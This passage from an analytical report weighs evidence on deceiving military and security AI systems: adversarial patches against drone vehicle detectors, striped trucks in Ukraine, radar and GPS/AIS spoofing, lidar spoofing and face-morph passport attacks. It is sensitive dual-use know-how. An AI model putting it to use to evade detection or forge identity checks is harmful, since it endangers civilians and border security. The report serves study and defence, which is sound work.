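The strips around the car worked best on stored images, but the roof sheet generally worked better when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground have to line up with the car, and small errors in placement or changes in viewpoint disturb that alignment. A sheet on the roof stays in the same place relative to the car.

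These ratios do not directly give the share of frames in which the detector missed the car. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the operator's threshold is 0.5. A ratio of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.27 and hides the car, while a ratio of 0.75 lowers it to about 0.68, which still triggers an alert. The same method could therefore hide one car and fail to hide another in the same car park.

In an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues also reported success in hiding cars with patches on their roofs or around them. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du's team installed patches on and near real cars, allowed for atmospheric conditions and distance, and found that the attack carried over to the physical world. *CBA* (2023) describes this as one of the first such demonstrations on aerial imagery. However, the caption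 above Woo and Lee's printed results cites the paper by Du and colleagues, so the two may not be independent evidence.

Differences in filming and patch training probably help explain why RAND's test failed when others succeeded. Woo and Lee filmed from 40 to 60 m, whereas RAND filmed mostly from 122 m. Woo and Lee also made their patches for roughly the right scale and varied size, angle and lighting during training. RAND's 1.2 m patch would be only about seven pixels wide from 122 m in the camera simulated by Shrestha and colleagues. RAND's own camera recorded more pixels per frame, so the patch may have been slightly wider in its footage.

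Shrestha and colleagues also ran a physical test on a much smaller scale, putting printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographing them indoors and on a driveway. They converted each camera distance into an equivalent drone altitude, since a small model photographed from nearby can fill as many pixels as a real truck photographed from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal, and 21 pairs fell within the simulated range of altitudes. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal.

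Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't prove that the attack never works. The highest success rate still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121, which is below the 0.133 limit. If that were the true rate and the attempts were independent, all 21 would fail about 7 per cent of the time. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing 0.121 from zero would take around 100 pairs. The one success they saw, in which the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, was at an equivalent altitude below the simulated range. They warn against citing the 0.133 limit as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

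The study's most useful contribution may be its comparison of computed decals with an ordinary, unoptimised decal of the same size. In simulation, the computed decals made the four detectors miss between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of vehicles, and the ordinary decal made them miss between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent. For any one detector, the miss rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher with the computed decals than with the ordinary one.

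Woo and Lee's figures support a similar conclusion. On stored images, a random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and the computed patch cut it to 6. Woo and Lee attribute the decline mainly to the computed pattern, but the random pattern alone produced almost three quarters of it. Measured by average score reduction, the random pattern achieved only about two fifths of the computed patch's effect. They report no test with a printed random pattern, so their outdoor results can't show how much the computation contributed.

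### Whether computed patches are practical

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know about the opponent's model and can't control the camera's angle or distance. For long-range surveillance, they estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field, so it couldn't be used on moving vehicles. They also could not reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the researchers had selected their best examples.

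Hartnett and colleagues also argue that cheaper methods often work better. In their example, someone could compute a patch that stops a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign, but could also cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. The comparisons with random patterns and ordinary decals support this. In one simulated test of a segmentation model, a plain grey square caused failure on 8.2 per cent of vehicles, compared with 12.7 per cent for the computed, printable decal, which suggests that an army could get much of the decal's benefit from a tarpaulin.

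RAND's football-field estimate is less convincing as a general rule. The size a patch needs depends on how much ground each pixel covers, and a long lens can keep that figure small even from far away. At 0.3 m per pixel, a patch must be about 11 m wide to span 36 pixels, which is still too big to fit on an 8 m truck. It needs to be as long as a football field only at around 3 m per pixel, where the same truck is less than three pixels long and hard to detect anyway. RAND's larger patch for the satellite-trained model was 320 pixels wide, or 96 m at the resolution of the model's training images, so the estimate may reflect RAND's design as much as any physical limit.

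Zhang and colleagues also argue that a patch that works in 99 per cent of video frames would not prevent a detector from tracking a vehicle. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds. They acknowledge in a note that this assumes success in one frame is independent of success in the next.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch's results in them are unlikely to be independent. If they were, a patch that works in 99 per cent of frames would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of hiding a vehicle for ten seconds at 30 frames per second. If the patch instead worked or failed for the whole ten seconds, depending on the drone's position, the chance would be 99 per cent. The chance in real footage is probably between these two figures. The dependence can also hurt the attacker, because a drone that moves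 to an angle where the patch fails may see the vehicle clearly for a long time.

The conclusion also covers only concealment. RAND left deception for later work, although its patches seemed better suited to deception than to concealment. They filled stored images with false detections, and printed versions still did this in close-up photographs. RAND's evidence doesn't establish whether a large patch on the ground could cause false detections from operational heights.

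Military drones have also changed since RAND's 2022 report, which imagined aircraft watching from far away. An attack drone flies all the way to its target, so its camera gets close enough to resolve a patch. A roof patch may still do little if the drone approaches at a shallow angle. RAND, Woo and Lee, and Shrestha and colleagues computed their patches using the weights of at least one of the models they attacked. A patch used against an opponent's unknown software would have to work on a model it was not computed for, and still work once printed.

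RAND's scepticism about hiding vehicles with computed patches is well founded for high-altitude surveillance. The question remains open for low-flying drones, and no large outdoor test that includes random patterns and an unknown detector has settled it.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes. The news organisation RFE/RL linked the paint to a Ukrainian campaign against supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. The drones in use include the Hornet, a US-made model that reportedly costs $6,000. An operator selects an object, which software may already have flagged, and the drone flies at it, so one person might be able to supervise several drones.

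The striped pattern on the trucks resembles "dazzle" camouflage. It is probably not an adversarial example, since nothing in the report suggests that anyone used a model to compute it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes make the trucks out-of-distribution inputs, because they no longer resemble the training images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, agreed that patterns missing from a drone's training data would affect its detector.

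De Cubber also explained that developers can't simply make the detector more tolerant, because they don't want one trained to recognise military buses to flag school buses too. The roads in this campaign carry both civilian and military traffic, so a detector that accepts any truck-shaped object will find the striped trucks along with many civilian ones. Accepting only familiar military colours is safer for civilians but makes the detector easier to evade with paint.

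There are also good reasons to doubt that the paint offers much protection. Humphreys noted that a person can easily see through the disguise, and the stripes may even draw an operator's attention. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. If so, the paint would help mainly by preventing the software from flagging a truck. Once an operator has selected the truck, the software may be able to follow it without recognising it as military, and high-contrast stripes could make it easier to follow. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets on its own, in which case the paint would matter more.

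A thermal camera forms its image from emitted heat, so a warm engine can reveal a truck whatever its colour. The stripes might show up faintly if the black areas warm more in sunlight, but they wouldn't look the way they do in daylight video. The experts' arguments concern visible appearance, so they aren't evidence that the stripes protect against a drone that uses thermal images.

Any advantage may also be short-lived. Humphreys said that developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that Russian crews could then change the pattern. They may already be doing so, since later photographs show a truck with black and white swirls. Brave1's spokesman said both sides were continually adapting but gave no details.

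Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the defender's prospects. They write that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once someone has noticed it, and estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice an attack is harder to predict, because it depends on luck and on how often people check the system's output. Stripes are easy to notice, though, and every drone that films a striped truck supplies new training images. But Russian crews can repaint a truck without collecting any data.

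Nobody has published measurements that show whether the stripes work. The photographs show only that crews painted the trucks. A useful comparison would need the number of striped and plain trucks on the same roads and how often drones found and hit each kind. Even a lower loss rate for striped trucks wouldn't prove that the stripes worked if crews painted the most valuable vehicles first and drove them more carefully.

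The evidence for an earlier Russian measure is slightly better. In 2023, images showed Russian military aircraft parked with tyres on their wings. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called this a classic example of concealment and said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no error rates, but her job gave her good reason to know how such models behave. Tyres are the kind of cheap method, designed without computation, that RAND expected to compete with adversarial patches. RAND's doubts about computed patches are therefore no reason to think that vision models are hard to fool.

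### Decoys that fool people as well

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to try to draw incoming missiles onto empty concrete. These decoys copy the visible shape that people and software both use to recognise the real thing, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a quirk of one model. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, training data or architecture of the opponent's model, and retraining the model to ignore the shape could make it miss real aircraft.

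Distance ruins an adversarial patch but usually helps a decoy. At 0.3 m per pixel, a camera can't record rivets, panel lines or brush marks, so a painter only has to get the outline and main colours right. Sharper images may help a defender spot a crude decoy, but they would also preserve more of an adversarial patch.

An aircraft painted on the ground casts no shadow and looks flat from a low angle. An inflatable or wooden model solves both problems but costs more and takes longer to build. Neither necessarily produces the heat or radar echo of a real aircraft, so a second type of sensor may reveal the decoy. Crews also have to make the setting plausible, because an analyst may become suspicious of an aircraft that never moves.

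Unlike a hidden truck, a successful decoy produces an alert at a known place, which analysts can check against later images. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defender can immediately use such false alarms as training data. This helps if the decoys share a recognisable flaw, such as a missing shadow, but does little against a good full-size replica of an aircraft, because a camera may record nothing that distinguishes it from the real one.

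## False signals against radar, navigation and laser sensors

An opponent can deceive radar, satellite navigation and laser sensors more directly than by using a replica aircraft. These sensors work by timing radio waves or light, so an opponent with a transmitter can send them a false signal. The measurement is then wrong before any model processes it.

When an opponent falsifies a sensor's measurement, even a perfect model would go wrong, and so would a person who had only that sensor's data. Retraining can't recover information that the sensor never recorded. An adversarial patch on a truck, by contrast, exploits the model and leaves the picture accurate, so a person who looks at it still sees the truck, and retraining may correct the error. Analysts can therefore test any wrong report by checking whether a careful person could have read the same data correctly.

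### Radar images and false echoes

A SAR sensor flies past a scene and sends radar pulses out to one side. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it:

r = ct/2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo. The time is halved because the pulse travels out and back. Delay alone can't separate two objects at the same distance. But as the sensor moves, its distance to each object changes slightly differently, and the processor uses these changes to place each echo along the flight path. Combining echoes from the whole path gives the detail of a much longer antenna.

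Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) usually produces a grey image in which strong reflectors look bright. Vehicles and buildings tend to stand out because their smooth surfaces and right angles send pulses back to the sensor. SAR works at night and through vegetation or snow, but Zhang and colleagues note that only highly trained analysts can read the images, which makes the job tempting to automate.

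An opponent can interfere with radar by putting out a corner reflector, which has three reflective surfaces that meet at right angles and return a pulse towards its source. Even a small one makes a spot bright enough to obscure nearby objects. The reflector's echo is real, but an opponent can also use a transmitter to send false echoes. If the transmitter repeats a pulse one microsecond late, the radar places the object 150 m too far away. False echoes must also change correctly as the sensor flies past to form a convincing object in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, so the opponent has to track the sensor very accurately.

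Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors in simulation. They trained a detector on scenes made by pasting radar images of ten types of military vehicle onto larger radar backgrounds, then added computed reflections to the test images. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision calculated for each class and then averaged over all K classes:

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_K)/K

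In this test, K was 10. A detection counted as correct only if the box was accurate and the vehicle type was right, so a lower mAP can mean the model missed vehicles or confused one type with another.

| Simulated test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

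The retraining result suggests that the vehicles were still recognizable in the image, but the original model had never learned to recognize them with a bright spot on top. If the reflectors had erased the vehicles from the image, more training could not have restored the score.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for the three reflector positions that would raise the model's loss the most. In the few images they tried, the best positions were all near one vehicle, so reflectors there would do little to hide any others.

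They concluded that AI adds little vulnerability to synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An opponent who puts reflectors on a vehicle draws attention to it, since software without AI can detect the bright spots and the defender may send a camera to look. Larger reflectors could probably hide a whole scene from both people and AI. A good transmitter could probably do the same, so an opponent who has one gains nothing by limiting it to patterns that fool only a model.

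This argument is persuasive for concealment, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one simulated model whose initial score was mediocre, and Zhang and colleagues retrained it against the same kind of reflector in the same position. A model trained that way might also learn that a bright spot marks a vehicle. An opponent could then cause false alarms by leaving reflectors in an empty field, and the 56 per cent score doesn't show whether that would work.

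According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a simulation study of reflector attacks, nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) recognition system, even though researchers routinely call their simulated attacks "physical". Most proposed attacks use corner reflectors, while others use "SAR stickers", whose physical properties are uncertain.

False echoes are an established military technique against radars that track aircraft. Griessel (2026), in *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets*, describes a small flying decoy that captures radar pulses and returns altered copies. It spreads the copies out in time to seem as large as a fighter, and adds the flicker that a jet engine's turning blades produce in an echo. Radar software can use that flicker to identify aircraft, so the decoy could fool a classifier that is working correctly.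 The decoy's internal design is secret and Griessel's explanation draws on a patent, so the article supports the principle but does not show how often the deception succeeds.

### False positions from satellite navigation

Navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver works out its distance to each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. Because the receiver's own clock is imprecise, it has to solve for the clock error as well:

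ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position and b is the receiver's clock error. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones and timed to fit a different place. An error of one microsecond in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 m. If every signal is late by the same amount, the receiver's calculation treats the delay as a clock error and the position stays correct, so the spoofer has to shift the signals relative to one another. When the timings are consistent, the receiver displays a wrong position that looks normal. Jamming drowns out the real signals instead, and the receiver usually loses its position.

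A counterfeit GPS signal can mislead people beyond the ship that receives it. Large ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, explain that civilian GPS signals typically carry no encryption or authentication. The ship's navigation system therefore accepts a counterfeit signal and passes the false position to the transponder, which sends it to nearby ships and monitoring services, so an analyst ashore sees the same wrong position as the crew.

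A crew can also broadcast a false position while its GPS works normally. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors shipping, found four tankers doing this in February 2023, when Western countries were restricting Russian oil. The tankers appeared to be in the western Black Sea but were hundreds of miles away.

A false AIS track can be created without a ship. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes nine Swedish naval vessels that appeared on AIS in February 2021 as if on manoeuvres. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Analysts found a pattern in the messages that distinguished them from genuine broadcasts, then searched a global database for it. Between August 2020 and July 2021, nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had track segments with the same pattern.

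The analysts confirmed 15 of these cases, involving ships from seven countries, by comparing the tracks with satellite images taken at the same time. One track showed the 283 m British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth off Ireland with five other warships, but the satellite image showed none of the six. When the analysts checked the 15 vessels' normal broadcasts in the same way, there was always a ship at the position AIS gave. The remaining cases are only suspected, many because no satellite passed overhead at the right time.

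Some of the tracks could have served as a pretext for force. Confirmed and suspected false segments showed 11 warships from NATO countries and their allies entering Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to a Russian naval base in Crimea while a webcam showed it docked in Odesa. Four days later, the ship actually passed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch doesn't know who made the tracks or how they entered the data.

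### What false tracks do to monitoring software

Software that looks for suspicious ships usually learns normal movement from past traffic. *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023) describes methods that group old AIS tracks into common sea routes and flag ships that leave them. Other methods compare a ship's reported movement with a statistical model, or look for gaps that suggest the crew has switched off its transponder. A few flag ships that enter a closed zone.

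False position reports can mislead ship-tracking software even when it applies its rules correctly, and the resulting error depends on what is falsified. A spoofer who shifts the reported positions of every ship in an area creates a burst of false positives, among which a smuggler's real detour is easy to overlook. A tanker crew that broadcasts an ordinary voyage somewhere else is trying to cause a false negative, since a track along a normal route triggers no alert. A fabricated warship can move at a believable speed along a believable course and still set off a zone alarm for an incursion that never happened.

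Analysts look for ships that meet at sea because the crews may be transferring oil or contraband. If spoofing places n ships at the same point, the software can register up to n(n − 1)/2 false meetings, which is 4,950 for 100 ships. On 21 October 2026, the shipping intelligence firm Windward counted 293 jammed vessels and 8,487 false ship-to-ship meetings in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis*.

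Spoofing can also make ships appear to follow straight courses they aren't on. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports that in March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing directly towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the deception because the tracks didn't match the ships' reported headings. Kpler, an energy analytics firm, began filtering out false port calls and crossings of the strait. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* warns of regulatory and commercial consequences when automated compliance systems misread such positions. For example, a ship falsely shown in an Iranian port could appear to have broken sanctions.

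Software can also search for spoofing, as Raymaker and colleagues did with AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their program predicts each ship's next position by assuming that it keeps its speed and course. It flags a report that lies more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or puts the ship on land. An episode begins when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window are flagged. The program then looks for places where the false movements of several ships coincide.

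The program found 17,936 episodes, most of them shorter than an hour, and 31 zones where they recurred. Raymaker and colleagues see strong evidence of GPS spoofing in at least 22 of the zones, and 13 of the 31 match incidents that others had documented. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the program on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, and it flagged no more than 1 per cent of vessels in any port. These checks are indirect because no independent record of the ships' true positions exists on this scale.

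The strict rules are necessary because AIS data contain many ordinary faults. Before any filtering, 36 per cent of vessels had at least one report more than 5 km from the predicted position. In the Gulf of Mexico, where nobody had publicly reported spoofing, the strict rules identified 13 affected vessels in the peak month, while a looser rule that counted any single anomalous report identified 1,196. Faulty equipment could explain most of the difference, and the right threshold depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

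Strict rules can also miss slow spoofing. Suppose a spoofer makes a ship's reported position drift by an extra 2 knots. After an hour the position is 3.7 km wrong, but each one-minute report adds only about 60 m of error. The program updates its prediction after every report, so the gap between the predicted and reported positions may never approach 5 km. The program also excludes anomalies that affect a single ship. This filters out most crews that falsify their own tracks, but it also excludes a spoofer who targets one warship. Raymaker and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound.

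### How common the interference is

The clearest case of physical damage is that of the MSC Antonia, a 75,000-ton container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to GPS spoofing and found the same pattern of false straight lines in January data from the same place. The false position apparently misled the people and equipment navigating the ship, so the harm did not depend on monitoring software.

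That October, ships reported another rise in interference in the Gulf and the Red Sea. JMIC (2025), a multinational centre that advises merchant shipping, said military activity in the Gulf was the likely cause. The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025) reported that Qatar told all vessel owners to temporarily stop sailing because of what it called a technical fault in GPS.

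Reported interference was much higher during the war with Iran. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites Windward's count of more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes. Some appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. On 10 March, JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours. Interference reports were below their March peak by August, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British office that collects ships' incident reports. But JMIC still described the interference as recurring in late September, and Gulf News cites a count of 18,049 anomalous AIS positions from UKMTO's weekly overview of 23 October.

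These figures don't form a trend, because some count ships, some count events and others count individual position reports. Several also combine jamming with spoofing. Fewer reports can also mean fewer ships. In August, AIS showed traffic through the strait about 90 per cent below its pre-war level. Commercial shipping may not have been the target. Hunt reports that armed forces jam and spoof navigation signals to divert drones and missiles, and that merchant ships are caught in the interference. Even so, the evidence that satellite-navigation spoofing works in the field is far stronger than the evidence for any adversarial pattern.

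### False points from laser ranging

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and calculates distance with the same formula as radar. It does this at many angles to build a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a sensor registers an attacker's pulse as a reflection of its own pulse. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires creates a point 15 m away, whether or not anything is there.

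Spoofing a lidar sensor, however, does not necessarily make the perception model detect a false object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying spoofed points from indoor experiments to Baidu Apollo, a self-driving software system, produced no false obstacle, even with different shapes. One likely reason is that the spoofing laser covered too few vertical angles for the points to resemble a vehicle.

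Other models were easier to fool. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) placed clusters of false points a few metres ahead of a vehicle in the data given to three lidar-only detectors. It defines the attack success rate for false positives as:

success rate = false objects detected / targeted attempts

For false negatives, the numerator is the number of real objects missed. With enough false points, the attack had a consistently high success rate on all three detectors and required no knowledge of their internals. These were software tests, so the results depend on an attacker being able to get the points into a moving vehicle's sensor.

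Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used real ground vehicles to test an attack on localisation, in which software finds a vehicle's position by fitting the current point cloud to a stored map. False points can shift the fit to the wrong place, especially in locations with fewer distinctive features. Nagata and colleagues calculated a vulnerability score to find such locations. Their attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is wider than a typical traffic lane, in all three localisation programs they tested.

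Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where buildings and walls give the software plenty to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks work much better there when the false points move in a coordinated way. It also proposes a defence that uses motion sensors inside the vehicle. The research concerns civilian vehicles, but the weakness could matter to a military robot that relies on lidar when an opponent jams satellite navigation.

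An attacker may be able to deceive a laser sensor without a laser of their own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors to redirect the sensor's beams, which can add an object to the point cloud or remove one. The study modelled the effect from measurements and then tested the consequences in a driving simulator, where the software made hazardous manoeuvres. It did not test whether a vehicle on a real road would do the same.

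Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which should make it harder to place a false point at a chosen distance. However, *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a way to remove objects from these sensors' data without matching their timing. A missing object leads to a crash only if the rest of the system fails to correct the error. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how this can happen. The lidar detector misses an object, the fused estimate follows the lidar over the other sensors, and the vehicle plans a route through the object. The attack also has to continue with little interruption while the vehicle is close.

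### Attacks on radio-signal classifiers

Intelligence agencies use software to sort intercepted radio signals, for example by transmission type or transmitter. In principle, someone who controls the transmitter can add a small computed disturbance to the signal, just as an attacker changes pixels in an image. The intended recipient can still understand the message, but the agency's classifier mislabels the signal. The receiver measures the altered signal correctly, so this is an attack on the model. Someone who imitates another transmitter closely enough would instead be falsifying the evidence itself, and a human analyst might make the same mistake as the classifier.

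A disturbance computed on a laptop must still work after noise, reflections from buildings and the opponent's receiver have altered it. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted communications, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people. They didn't test radar or other non-voice signals, partly to keep their report unclassified.

The software identified the speaker correctly 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings. An adversarial attack that added inaudible, computed noise reduced this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate, which discards some of the audio, reduced it to 32 per cent. Turning down the volume had little effect. Static and the lower sampling rate are simpler than the computed attack but reduced accuracy more, much as ordinary decals and tarpaulins can be about as effective as adversarial patches.

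The comparison puts the computed attack at a slight disadvantage, because it was designed to make transcription software write the wrong words, a task at which it did much better. In one example, a recording of "we plan on retreating" sounded unchanged to a listener, but the software transcribed it as "continue forward". The attacker needed full knowledge of the transcription model. The computed noise was also harder to spot in a statistical comparison of the recordings than the cruder changes, which stood out clearly.

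All these results came from audio files. When Zhang and colleagues sent original and altered recordings over a real radio link, the received audio had so much static that the transcription software couldn't process either properly.

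## Impersonation of faces and voices

The speaker-identification software that Zhang and colleagues attacked works much like face recognition. A neural network turns each recording or photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that developers also call a template or an embedding. They train the network so that two pictures of one person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, and pictures of different people don't. A common way to compare two vectors, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

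s(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

The similarity score s is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. When every vector has length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2s), so higher similarity means shorter distance. The software reports a match if s is above a threshold. A passport check requires one comparison, but to search a watchlist or identify an unknown speaker, the software compares the new vector with every stored one.

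*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) distinguishes impersonation, in which an attacker wants to match someone else, from evasion, in which the attacker wants to match nobody. The attacker can show the sensor a copy, such as a photograph or a mask, or submit a merged photograph that matches two people. The attacker can also feed synthetic media into the software behind the camera, or add a computed disturbance to a real face or voice.

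Stolen face-recognition templates can give an impersonator a face to copy. Someone with machine-learning expertise and example pairs of images and templates can usually reconstruct a face from its template, according to 2025 slides from the US standards agency NIST, published by the identity forum ID4Africa.

### The two error rates

Many systems check for fakes separately from the comparison itself. Testers measure this check by two rates:

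- attacks accepted = attacks classed as genuine / all attacks;
- genuine users rejected = genuine users classed as attackers / all genuine users.

Test reports use APCER for the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine, and BPCER for the share of genuine pictures that it flags as attacks. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so neither means much alone. Ngan and colleagues therefore report how many attacks get through when the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine pictures. A passport gate with that setting will turn away more than 1 per cent of genuine travellers, because some also fail to match their own passport photographs.

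### Copies held up to the camera

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of spoofing attacks and 21,000 genuine images. The algorithms had to judge an existing image, without special lighting or asking the person to blink or turn their head. Some border posts work this way, sending a picture from an ordinary camera to a server for checking.

The table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine pictures. Developers could submit one function to detect impersonation and another to detect evasion.

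| Attack | Missed by the best impersonation detector | Missed by the best evasion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or picture on a tablet | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers detected well, so the public knows less about the more effective ones. Every algorithm did worse when zooming in removed the edge of the photograph or tablet and the hands holding it. This suggests that they had relied partly on those surroundings.

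These figures overstate how well any single product performs, because different algorithms came first in different rows. An agency that buys one algorithm also gets its weaker results. Combining the scores of four good algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm in every impersonation category. The silicone-mask test used only 207 pictures, so even zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.4 per cent. All the attacks had appeared in public documents, so developers could have prepared for them.

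### One photograph that matches two people

Face-morphing software blends photographs of two people into one. The simplest explanation of why the result can match both is geometric. If two vectors of length 1 have similarity s, a vector exactly halfway between them has this similarity to each:

√((1 + s)/2)

For two unrelated people, s is about 0 and the halfway vector scores about 0.71 against both. At a threshold of 0.5, both people match the morph. A real morph needn't fall exactly halfway, but Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, also describe morph scores as falling between those of a genuine pair and those of two strangers. Raising the threshold above 0.71 would exclude the morph in this example, but it would also reject more genuine travellers, since ageing and poor photographs lower their scores.

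Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026 that leading developers had cut the ordinary miss rates of their face recognition software over seven years, but the software remained almost as vulnerable to morphs. NIST hopes that software able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs, because both tasks require separating very similar faces.

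An opponent could use a morph, a photograph that blends two faces, to get an agent a genuine passport. An accomplice with no criminal record applies for the passport with a morph of the accomplice and the agent, and both can travel on it. Its chip and printing pass every test for forgery because they are genuine. A border officer may also think the photograph looks like whichever of them presents it, especially if the two are of the same sex and similar in age and race.

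Researchers have built two kinds of morph detector. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, mainly for traces that the blending software left. A differential detector compares it with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at the gate, and relies more on differences in identity. An August 2025 announcement by NIST gives results for the best of each:

- Single-image detectors caught up to 100 per cent of morphs made with software they had trained on, at 1 per cent false alarms, but well below 40 per cent of those from unfamiliar software.
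- Differential detectors caught between 72 and 90 per cent across different kinds of morphing software.

An attacker chooses the software, so the single-image detector's 100 per cent result is a poor guide to how well it protects against attacks. The differential result is more useful to a border agency, but it comes too late to stop the passport from being issued.

Both kinds of detector have improved a great deal. In 2020, the single-image detectors tested in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues) generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs at the same rate of false alarms. Printing and scanning the photographs, as many countries do with postal applications, made most of them label nearly every photograph a morph.

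Nobody knows how many passports with morphed photographs are in use. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases were discovered during ordinary border and immigration work. They cite reports from Slovenia and reports of activists who got a blended photograph into a German passport in 2018. They think the most effective remedy is to have a trusted person or machine take the photograph, so that the applicant can't edit it beforehand.

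### Synthetic media behind the camera

In an injection attack, an attacker who controls the phone or computer uses software that imitates a camera to send a synthetic video straight to the identity check. The attacker holds nothing up to a real camera, so there is no paper edge, screen glare or visible hand to reveal the fake. Ngan and colleagues left these attacks out of their test, so the low miss rates for photographs and masks don't measure how often identity checks miss injected video.

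Commercial laboratories now test for injection attacks. In December 2025, Biometric Update reported an announcement by FaceTec, which sells face-verification software, that none of 48 injection attacks had fooled its product. This is the company's own claim and covers only one product. Injection matters most when people use their own devices to apply for documents or log in. At a border gate, the agency owns the camera, so an attacker would have to tamper with the equipment.

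Voice systems are more exposed because a telephone caller supplies the audio. The caller can play cloned speech into the line, and the receiving system has no video to confirm that a person is speaking.

### Synthetic speech from unfamiliar generators

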